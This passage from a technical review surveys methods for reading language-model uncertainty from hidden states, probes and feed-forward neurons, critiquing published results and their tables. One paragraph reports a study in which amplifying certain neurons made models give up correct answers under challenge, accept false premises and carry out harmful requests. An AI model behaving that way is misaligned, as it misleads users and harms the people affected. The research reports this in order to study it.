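| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.671 |

Averaging helps the two larger models but not the smallest. Even the best value is modest, so the built-in direction from "No" to "Yes" seems a weak substitute for a trained one.

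Another label-free score measures how strongly an intermediate layer favours a single next token. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, apply the logit lens to a hidden state, including the model's final rescaling step, and find the top token $c$ at that layer. If $z$ is the rescaled state, the score is

$$g(z)=\frac{(e_c\cdot z)^2}{\|z\|^2}.$$

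With $e_c=(1,0)$, the state $(3,4)$ scores 0.36 and the state $(4,3)$, which is closer in direction to $e_c$, scores 0.64. Liu and colleagues call this score a squared cosine, but a cosine would also divide by the length of $e_c$. Without that division, doubling the length of a token's output vector quadruples its score at the same angle, so some words will look more certain than others only because their vectors are longer.

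Liu and colleagues computed the score at every step while Llama-3.2-1B generated solutions to GSM8K problems. Correct solutions tended to have higher scores than wrong ones. The difference was clearest at the last of the 16 layers and already visible in the two layers before it. They use the score mainly to improve answers, by shifting the hidden states of upper layers in the direction that raises it. This increased the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.2% to 36.2%. Like semantic entropy, the score can miss a false fact that the model has learned.

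### Agreement between layers

A model's layers could also reveal uncertainty by how quickly they settle on a result. Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, noticed with the logit lens that familiar names and phrases often reach the top in earlier layers than less certain tokens. To measure this without the lens, they compare each layer's hidden state with the last one:

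$$s^{(\ell)}=\cos\big(h^{(\ell)},h^{(L)}\big).$$

For each token of the answer, they smooth the curve of $s^{(\ell)}$ and find the layer $\tau$ where it bends most sharply, searching from layer 10 upwards. They then calculate two scores. Stability is 1 minus the variance of $s$ up to layer $\tau$. Convergence is the average slope from there to the last layer:

$$\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\big(s^{(\ell)}-s^{(\ell-1)}\big)=\frac{1-s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}.$$

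The right-hand side follows because neighbouring terms cancel and $s^{(L)}=1$. Bu and colleagues intend convergence to show whether the model moves decisively or hesitantly towards its final state, but the formula depends only on the layer where the curve bends and the similarity at that layer, not on the curve's path from there to the final layer. In a 32-layer model with a bend at layer 24, a similarity of 0.6 gives a convergence of 0.05, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.10.

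The token's score is the mean of its stability and convergence. The answer's score is the sum of its token scores, weighted by how much one broadly attending head in the last layer attends to each token. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this gave an AUROC of 0.837 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.751 for semantic entropy. With Qwen 7B on CoQA, stability alone reached 0.511 and convergence alone 0.474, but the two together reached 0.767. Such a large jump from two scores near chance is surprising, though it can happen if their errors cancel. Bu and colleagues say that each score is effective by itself, but these results don't support that. The method needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

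### Learning a weight for every layer

A probe can also read all layers and learn how much to use each. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProbPlug*, do this for tasks in which the model answers yes or no, such as whether a text message is spam. They take the hidden states at the generated answer token, transform each with a small network, and compute a key $k_\ell$ and a value $v_\ell$ from the result. A learned query $q$ then determines the weights:

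$$\alpha_\ell=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_\ell/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad p=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell v_\ell+b\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the length of the keys. Because the keys come from the hidden states, the weights can differ from one question to the next.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by area under the precision-recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC. On spam messages with Qwen3-8B, ProbPlug scored 0.976, SAPLMA 0.959 and the output probability 0.920. Without its layer weighting, ProbPlug scored 0.952, so the weighting accounts for its lead over SAPLMA.

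When the model was confident, the weights were concentrated in layers 0 to 5 and 30 to 35 of 36. Wang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contribute little to confidence. The weights are poor evidence for this, because each hidden state includes what earlier layers added. If layer 32 still holds what a probe could have read at layer 18, the query can give layer 18 little weight even though a probe attached only there would do well. The task was also spam detection, which is very different from recalling a fact.

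In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fit two linear models that predict each layer's hidden state from the previous one, one on questions the language model got right and one on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they check which of the two better predicts the actual states. They then combine the results from all layers using a regression restricted to a small number of features.

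Using plain hidden states worked about as well as using the linear models. The table compares results on the multiple-choice test MMLU for the output probability alone, combined with plain hidden states, and combined with the best version of the linear models.

| Model | Output probability | With hidden states | With linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
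| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

How much the inner layers add depends heavily on the model. In Llama and Ministral, the output probability already contains nearly all the information these probes can extract, while in Qwen3 it lacks much of it. Dakhmouche and colleagues found a more consistent advantage for the inner layers on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and then judges it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a sparse probe on the internal states reached an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.829 for semantic entropy.

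### Which layer reads best

In *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) compared only two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the 16th and the last. Their system, at the bank Capital One, uses retrieved documents to answer questions from customer-support agents. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, uses the hidden states of all the answer's tokens to determine whether the agent should see the answer. Subject experts graded the answers used to train this network.

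The table lists this result with the others. A dash means there is no AUROC to compare. Yin and colleagues' values are for TriviaQA.

| Study | Model | Token position | Label | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Before the answer | Correctness | 17 of 32 | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Before the answer | Correctness | 18 of 32 | – |
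| Yin and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | End of question | Semantic entropy | 31 of 32 | 0.88 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | End of question | Semantic entropy | 31 of 32 | 0.89 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | End of question | Semantic entropy | 22 of 28 | 0.86 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2B chat | Before the answer | Correctness | 13 of 18 | 0.73 |
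| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Near end of prompt | Correctness | 27 of 32 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Whole answer | Correctness | 16, narrowly ahead of 32 | 0.77 (probably layer 32) |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Each generated token | Correctness | 16 of 16 | – |

The clearest disagreement is between Cohen and colleagues, who found peaks near the middle layers, and Yin and colleagues, who found them near the end. The model family can't be the reason, because both studies tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Yin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions, but Cohen and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved the peak of Llama-3.1-8B several layers earlier, so it should have made Yin and colleagues' peaks earlier too. The family does seem to matter in other cases. Yin and colleagues' best layers for Llama-3.1-8B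 barely changed between datasets (31, 32 and 31), but for Qwen2.5-7B they were 22, 19 and 28.

Timing doesn't explain the conflict either, since both groups read the hidden state before the answer. It could still matter elsewhere, because a probe that reads after the answer can use what the model wrote, while one that reads before it can only estimate whether the model will get the question right. Comparing both positions at every layer of one model would show whether timing moves the peak.

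The label is a more promising explanation. The last layers determine the probabilities from which the model samples its answers, so a late hidden state should predict semantic entropy well. Correctness also depends on whether the answer is true, which the final probabilities may reflect less directly. For Llama and Mistral, the table rows that use semantic entropy as the label all point to the last layers, and most of those that use correctness point to lower ones. The main exception, from Liu and colleagues, uses the logit lens, which favours late layers because the output matrix fits them best.

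Yin and colleagues convert each entropy to a label of 0 (known) or 1 (unknown), using the threshold that minimises the average squared gap between entropy and label. That threshold is always equivalent to 0.5, because any entropy above 0.5 is closer to 1 than to 0. If eight of ten sampled answers agree and the other two share a different meaning, the entropy is 0.50, so a question counts as unknown once about two of ten answers differ from the rest, whether or not the majority is right. Semantic entropy should perfectly predict labels made from it, but in their comparison it reached an AUROC of only 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. They may have computed it from separate samples or tested it against other labels. Either way, their AUROCs are hard to compare with those for correctness.

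The two studies also used different probes and metrics, so their different results cannot be credited to the label alone. Logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 weights, while Yin and colleagues' probe has more than 100 million and may find patterns in late layers that a linear probe misses. Yin and colleagues measured AUROC, whereas Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy and precision, which also depend on the cut-off. Precision, here the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong, dropped sharply in the last layers. A badly placed cut-off could cause such a drop even if the probes ranked answers as well as in earlier layers.

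Some of the differences between layers may also be too small to matter. In Huang and colleagues' system, about 100 of every 1,000 responses were wrong before filtering. With layer 32, the filter displayed 701 responses, about 35 of them wrong. With layer 16, the middle layer, it displayed 687, about 21 of them wrong. Both layers let through the same share of correct answers. Layer 16 does slightly better, but Huang and colleagues treat the two as equal, and without the number of test cases it is hard to tell whether the difference is more than chance.

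Yin and colleagues' threshold tests give a rough idea of the noise in their results. On medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.835 at the chosen threshold, 0.824 with the threshold raised by 0.10, and 0.833 with it raised by 0.20. These changes of up to about 0.01, with no clear direction, suggest that gaps of this size between neighbouring layers mean little. Phi-3.5-mini's performance also levelled off well before the last layer, although that layer was its best.

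Different labels and fairly flat curves could together explain most of the conflict, but none of these studies isolates the effect of the label. Researchers would need to train the same linear probe on both labels, with the same questions and model, and report AUROC with error bars for every layer. Until then, the best layer has to be determined separately for each model and task. Cohen and colleagues found the most reliable readings between half and three-quarters of the way up the model, which is a reasonable place to start when the label is correctness.

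### The best layer and the layers of recall

If probes detect successful recall, their performance should rise at the layers where recall happens. None of the studies in the table compares its best probing layer with the layers that recall facts in the same model. Teplica and colleagues traced recall and trained probes in the same models, but attached the probes only to the last layer. Ferrando and colleagues came closer with Gemma 2 2B, where features for known names reached nearly their full strength by layer 9 and attention heads in layers 18 and 20 extracted attributes. But those features distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, not correct answers from wrong ones.

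Cohen and colleagues' best layers, 17 and 18 of 32, are at almost the same relative depth as the attention head that extracts an athlete's sport in Pythia 2.8B (layer 16 of 32, counting from 0). This match does not show that probes at those layers detect recall. Cohen and colleagues' averages include mathematics and programming, where recalling a single fact plays a small part, and Skean and colleagues found that middle layers are often best for classifying and grouping texts in general. A probe that only detected hard types of question could therefore peak at the same depth as one that detected recall.

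Researchers could test this directly by tracing facts and training probes at every layer of one model, both at the subject and at the end of the question. They could then block attention from the last position to the subject, which stops the fact from reaching the last position. If the probe at the end of the question reads recall, its AUROC should fall sharply, and only from the blocked layers onwards. If the probe reads the question's difficulty, its AUROC should fall much less.

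### Cost and access

Reading hidden states takes much less time than sampling many answers. With Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.668, while semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds and reached 0.600. The probability of the whole answer had a higher AUROC than either, 0.685, and took 25.1 seconds, although Chen and colleagues describe Internal Confidence as the best in this comparison. They acknowledge elsewhere that their method still performs worse than methods that use the answer.

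These times overstate the advantage of the 0.3-second check when the user needs an answer anyway. The quickest method that reads the answer took 9.8 seconds, and presumably much of that went into writing the answer. The check is most useful when a low score lets the system skip the answer and instead search for documents or pass the question to a larger model.

Bu and colleagues report a similar gap. On some datasets, their method took about one hour of computation and the sampling baseline took 25 hours. The baseline generates five answers per question, which explains a factor of five. Bu and colleagues attribute the rest to other processing in the baseline's script.

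Huang and colleagues' method runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model a second time. This second run took 221 milliseconds on average when the network read layer 32 and 139 when it read layer 16, where the model could stop halfway. With faster serving software, the times were 206 and 127 milliseconds. Reading layer 16 therefore saves 37% to 38% of the time, somewhat less than the 42.5% they state in their text. They suggest that future versions could estimate confidence while the model writes, which would make the second run unnecessary.

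Trained probes also need labelled data before anyone can use them. Labelling 2,000 questions by sampling ten answers to each requires generating 20,000 answers. A system that sampled ten extra answers for every user's question would generate as many after 2,000 questions, so the probe soon requires less computation overall. For correctness labels, someone must also supply the right answers, which may require experts in specialised fields.

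All these methods need the model's hidden states, and an interface that returns only text or output probabilities doesn't provide them. The user must therefore run the model from its weights, or the provider must build the method into its own system. Internal Confidence and the logit-lens score also need the output matrix. Trained probes are specific to one model, because another model's hidden states have different coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. Huang and colleagues expect that using their method on another model could require adapting and retraining it.

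## Whether to read feed-forward activations, hidden states or outputs

Most confidence probes read hidden states, which mix the contributions of all earlier components. If feed-forward layers supply the facts, a probe might get a cleaner signal by reading those layers directly, using either a layer's output or the coefficients of single neurons. A method could also use only the model's final outputs, either token probabilities or sampled answers.

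### What each reading can contain

Liang and colleagues put these options in order. The component outputs, counting the original token vector as one, determine the hidden state. The final hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities of whole answers determine how probability spreads over meanings. Because each earlier item determines the later ones, it contains at least as much information as they do.

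Each step also loses information, which matters only if correctness depends on it. Suppose that on one question a feed-forward layer adds $(2,1)$ and an attention head adds nothing, and on another question the head adds $(2,1)$ and the layer adds nothing. The hidden state is the same for both. If the model tends to be right when the feed-forward layer supplies the answer and wrong when the head does, only a probe with access to the separate outputs can use that difference. Converting the hidden state to probabilities loses its length, because the model rescales it first, and grouping answers by meaning loses their wording.

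The argument supports feed-forward readings less than it seems to. It applies to the full set of component outputs, whereas one feed-forward layer's output is a single term in the sum and can easily contain less information than the hidden state. Also, a feed-forward layer computes its coefficients only from the hidden state that enters it, after the attention heads of the same layer have added their output, so any information the coefficients contain about the answer was already in that state.

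Reading neurons therefore can't provide information beyond that state, but it can make the information easier to use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each 0 or 1, and the model answers correctly when the entries are equal. No linear probe can separate $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. But two ReLU neurons with keys $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ both have coefficient 0 when the entries are equal, and one has coefficient 1 when they differ. A linear probe that adds the two coefficients therefore gets every case right.

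More information can also make a small probe worse, because it gives the probe more accidental patterns to fit. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and a feed-forward layer. At a single token, a probe on all component outputs would read 1,056 vectors, or about 4.3 million numbers, instead of the 4,096 in one hidden state.

### A test with nested features

Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether answers were correct, using three models and three datasets. TriviaQA and PopQA contain open-ended factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. The smallest feature set came from the model's main answer and 20 sampled ones, grouped by meaning. Three larger sets successively added token probabilities, hidden states and component outputs. The table gives the AUROC for each set.

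| Dataset | Model | Sampled meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden states | + component outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
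| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The order mostly holds, but the gains are small. Component outputs add 0.002 on average over the nine rows. Hidden states add 0.009, mostly from the instruction-tuned Qwen model on the two open-ended datasets. In the other seven rows, they add less than 0.004 on average.

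The AUROC falls in three places when the probe gets more features. On PopQA, for example, adding component outputs lowers it from 0.965 to 0.960. An ideal probe would ignore features that didn't help, so these drops come from the probe and its limited training data.

The sets are nested, so every column includes the 20 sampled answers. The table therefore shows what internal readings add to sampling, but not how well they work without it, which matters to anyone trying to avoid the computation sampling requires. The last column covers both attention heads and feed-forward layers, so it can't isolate the feed-forward layers' contribution.

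The gains nearly disappear on MMLU. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the format, because single-letter answers leave little room for varied outputs. They also used a simpler probe there, logistic regression, which may have made internal features harder to use.

Hidden states helped most with confident errors. Liang and colleagues progressively removed the questions on which the instruction-tuned Qwen model's token probabilities were low. On the open-ended datasets, the advantage of reading hidden states grew among the remaining answers. This is a better argument for reading hidden states than the average gain, because output probabilities do not reveal these errors.

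To find where the extra signal comes from, one study split the last hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token scores and a remainder that the output matrix nearly ignores. Entropy neurons write into directions like those in the remainder. A probe on the remainder alone predicted correctness well, but adding the remainder to the first part barely improved on the first part alone, so the signal in the remainder is mostly a duplicate.

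### Feed-forward outputs on factual questions

An earlier study found a much larger advantage for feed-forward layers. In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) recorded the attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state at every layer of LLaMA-2-7B, at the last token of the input. They trained a convolutional network to predict from these vectors whether the answer would be correct. Part of the training objective pulled examples with the same outcome together and pushed examples with different outcomes apart. The table shows the network's accuracy with each kind of vector alone and with all three.

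| Dataset | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Hidden states | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.703 | 0.504 | 0.627 | 0.751 |
| MMLU | 0.717 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.815 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.634 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 0.763 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.615 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.807 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.577 | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.791 |

Feed-forward outputs worked best for factual questions and attention outputs for reading comprehension. This fits the account in which feed-forward layers retrieve what the model has memorised and attention heads copy from the text. The pattern is hard to attribute to a weak network, because the same network gave opposite rankings on TriviaQA and SQuAD.

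The size of the gaps is harder to trust. Hidden states include everything the feed-forward layers have added, yet on TriviaQA the network did 7.6 percentage points worse with them than with feed-forward outputs. It may have had trouble extracting small additions from a large running sum. The gaps are also differences in accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, while Liang and colleagues report AUROC, which does not. Beigi and colleagues tested one model and gave the network no sampled answers. If sampled answers already contain most of the information in feed-forward outputs, both studies can be right.

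Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used a single number per feed-forward layer and token. They applied the logit lens just before and just after the layer and measured how much the distribution changed:

$$P_\ell=\mathrm{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before},\ell},\,q_{\text{after},\ell}\big).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If a layer moves two tokens from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.10. The scores from all layers were the input to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

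On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.715 and 0.768 for six models, and for five of them it was higher than with hidden states from the best single layer. On MMLU it was at most 0.555, close to chance, although MMLU was one of the datasets where Beigi and colleagues found feed-forward outputs most useful. A score that measures only how much a layer changes the prediction leaves out the direction of the change, which may be what matters on MMLU.

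The comparison also puts hidden states at a disadvantage. They came from one layer and one token, and a decision tree tests one entry at a time, so it has difficulty with a signal spread over many entries. The highest AUROCs on TriviaQA, from 0.747 to 0.847, came from logit-lens features such as the entropy at each layer, which are themselves calculated from hidden states. A few well-chosen summaries of every layer were evidently more useful to this classifier than thousands of raw entries from one layer.

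### Selecting individual neurons

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested whether selecting neurons from all layers gives a better signal than a hidden state with the same number of entries. They scored each neuron by

$$R_i=\big|\bar\delta_i^{\,\text{wrong}}-\bar\delta_i^{\,\text{correct}}\big|\,\|v_i\|, \qquad \delta_i=m_i-x\cdot k_i.$$

Here $m_i$, $v_i$ and $k_i$ are the neuron's coefficient, value and key, and the bars are averages over questions the model got wrong or right. If $\delta_i$ averages 0.5 on wrong answers and 0.2 on correct ones, and $v_i$ has length 2, the score is 0.6. The only justification for subtracting the dot product is that it worked well. The score does not account for how much $\delta_i$ varies within each group, so a noisy neuron can rank above a more reliable one.

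For each of three models, the researchers computed the scores at the last token before the answer on 8,000 CounterFact prompts, half of which the model answered correctly. They kept as many neurons as the hidden state has entries and trained new classifiers on these neurons for other datasets. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for classifiers that are small neural networks.

| Features | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
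|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.820 |
| Output of last feed-forward layer | 0.815 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| Selected neurons from all layers | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Hidden state at best layer | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.818 |
| Selected neurons up to that layer | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.821 |

The selected neurons beat the hidden state at the best layer by 0.002, 0.010 and 0.003 AUROC. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose that layer on the CounterFact data. Each AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so only the 0.010 lead, for Qwen, looks like more than noise. The comparison also isn't fully equal, despite the equal budget, because the neurons come from many layers and the hidden state comes from one. A selection of hidden-state entries from many layers would be a better match.

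With a few thousand neurons, it hardly mattered which ones were chosen. On CounterFact, linear probes on randomly drawn neurons did slightly better than probes on the selected ones in all three models (0.829 against 0.825 for Mistral, for example). The lowest-scoring neurons performed close to chance, so not every neuron carries the signal, but a random sample of this size includes enough that do.

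Selecting neurons helped when the probe could use only a few. On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons beat one on the last hidden state. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the linear probes used unscaled features, which can favor one kind of input over another. The selected neurons also beat random neurons from the same layers on TriviaQA at every set size from 4 to 256. On TruthfulQA, they did so at small sizes for Mistral and Llama, but never for Qwen.

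Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, selected far fewer neurons and read them while the model was writing its answer. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the actual answer. For each neuron, they measured its share of the feed-forward layer's output,

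$$\frac{\|m_i v_i\|}{\big\|\sum_j m_j v_j\big\|},$$

and averaged it separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the other tokens of those same answers. Its penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are what Gao and colleagues call H-Neurons, for hallucination.

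The table gives accuracies in percent, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets. Each test on real questions has equal numbers of correct and false answers, so guessing gives 50%. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as a medicine with a made-up name.

| Model | H-Neurons per 1,000 neurons | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NonExist |
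|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

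In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.02 per thousand is about nine of roughly 459,000 neurons. It is impressive that nine neurons predict anything on biomedical questions after training on trivia, but the same nine did worse than the random neurons on invented things.

The signal may extend beyond these few neurons. When several neurons carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the results of Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that such duplication is common. Gao and colleagues compared their neurons only with random ones, so their accuracies don't show that neurons are a better place to read the signal than hidden states.

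Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' coefficients by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises (one model described the colours of a cat's feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when challenged and carried out harmful requests. On average, the effect was stronger in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones, and compliance sometimes dipped at intermediate factors. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that false answers are one result of it.

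This evidence is causal, unlike NeuroActiSep's, although scaling the same number of random neurons would show how much of the effect is specific to these neurons. If the interpretation is right, these neurons don't store facts. They may predict errors because they are more active when the model answers regardless of whether it has the fact. Gao and colleagues report that suppressing or amplifying them isn't enough to control false answers while keeping the model helpful.

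### Random mixtures of layers

Another way to measure uncertainty is to disturb the model slightly and see whether its prediction changes. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in each of many runs and measures how much the predictions vary. In *FLUE* (AAAI 2025), Gao, Gong and colleagues aim to get a similar effect from a single run.

They start from the premise that knowledge is usually stored in the higher feed-forward layers, the contested view that also underlies DoLa. However, their method doesn't change the feed-forward layers or their weights. It adds randomness to the hidden states after the model has computed them:

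1. Choose a run of neighbouring layers, usually in the middle and upper part of the stack, whose hidden states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 on average.
2. For each entry $j$ of the hidden state at a token, draw random weights $w_{kj}$ that add up to 1 over the chosen layers $k$.
3. Mix the layers' values for that entry, $o_j=\sum_k w_{kj}\,h_j^{(k)}$.
4. Repeat the draw, for example ten times, and apply the output matrix to each mixture. The spread of the results gives the token's uncertainty.
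5. Use a second, trained model to turn the token uncertainties into a score for the whole answer.

Suppose three layers have the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for some entry. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give an average of 1.22, while weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.10. If all three layers had the value 1.2, every weighted average would be 1.2. The method therefore measures how much the layers differ. Bu and colleagues' stability and convergence scores also measure this, in another way.

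Gao and colleagues argue that the method approximates Monte Carlo dropout in the limit where the chosen layers become perfectly similar and the random weights become equal. But equal weights give the same mixture every time, leaving no spread to measure, whereas dropout would still vary. We can therefore infer little from this limit about how the method behaves with a similarity threshold of 0.75, and have to judge its value from the experiments.

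Averaged over eight models, the new method's AUROC was higher than that of semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.808 against 0.767), Natural Questions and SQuAD. It was lower on school mathematics (0.770 against 0.869) and biomedical questions (0.807 against 0.867). Over all five datasets, semantic entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.802 against 0.792. But the new method is much faster, taking 15 minutes in one test on LLaMA 2 7B where semantic entropy took 76.

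It did much worse than semantic entropy on LLaMA 3.1 8B, the newest model in the comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.635 against 0.805. Anyone who wants to use it on a current model would have to test it there first. It is also hard to tell how much the random mixing contributes, because step 5 uses a trained model and semantic entropy involves no such training.

These results are not evidence for the premise about feed-forward layers, because disagreement between the upper layers' hidden states could predict wrong answers even if attention heads stored every fact. Testing the premise would require adding randomness to the feed-forward layers themselves at several depths, and to the attention heads at the same depths for comparison.

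## What the internal signal measures and where it fails

If a probe predicts whether a model's answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.85, the hidden states must contain information that correlates with correctness. That information could be the model's familiarity with the subject, its recall of some association with the subject, the truth of the answer, or the difficulty of this type of question. These four are usually correlated, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them the probe detects.

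Detectors of these properties can give different results for the same question. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model might recall "Honolulu". It might answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. Or it might recall no city and output an arbitrary one, such as "Portland", because a city name fits the prompt. The table shows what a perfect detector of each property would report.

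| Property | "Honolulu", recalled | "Chicago", from an association | "Portland", guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with Obama | high | high | high |
| Recall of an association | high | high | low |
| Truth of the answer | high | low | low |
| Expected success on birthplace questions | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The bottom row assumes that the model gets 40% of birthplace questions right. The truth detector would catch both errors, "Portland" and "Chicago". A recall detector would catch only "Portland", and a familiarity detector would miss both, like the circuit that misfired on Andrej Karpathy's name.

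### False answers that draw on real associations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested whether probes can detect errors like "Chicago". They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly.

To sort the errors, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured the change in the output distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They classed a false answer as associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors for LLaMA-3-8B. The cut-off is strict, since many correct answers presumably fall below it too. The unassociated group therefore probably includes some errors that draw on the subject, but less strongly.

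The two groups differed along the whole route from subject to answer:

- At the subject's tokens, hidden states were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors they were up to about 5% shorter, mainly in layers 10 to 15.
- In the middle layers, attention brought much more information from the subject to the last position for associated errors and correct answers than for unassociated errors.
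- At the last position, the hidden states within each group were very similar in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for associated errors and correct answers, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. With little information about the person, the states stayed close to what the wording of the prompt produces.
- At the output, unassociated errors had a higher entropy.

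Cheang and colleagues also examined the value matrix of the feed-forward layers. For the subjects of unassociated errors, the neurons' coefficients aligned less closely with the directions that this matrix amplifies most, as one would expect if the layers had stored little about these people.

The attention result follows partly from how the researchers sorted the errors. Corrupting the subject's hidden states is not the fully independent check they present it as, because information from those states also has to travel through attention. The length of the subject's hidden-state vectors is better evidence because measuring it doesn't require blocking or corrupting anything.

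The table gives AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B. The first three rows are trained probes.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last layer's hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
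| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In Mistral-7B, the hidden state at the last token reached 0.63 and 0.92. Cheang and colleagues took this method from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Hadas Orgad and colleagues. They count that paper among the works that treat internal states as encoding correctness, and they present their own results as a challenge to that view.

Page views alone detect unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, only slightly below the best probe. They don't help detect associated errors, because most of those concern well-known people. Among the subjects with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest, the shares were 5%, 1% and 94%. Associated errors therefore made up almost 30% of errors about the most viewed subjects, but only about 1% of errors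 about the least viewed.

An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Associated errors were 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on these and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall.

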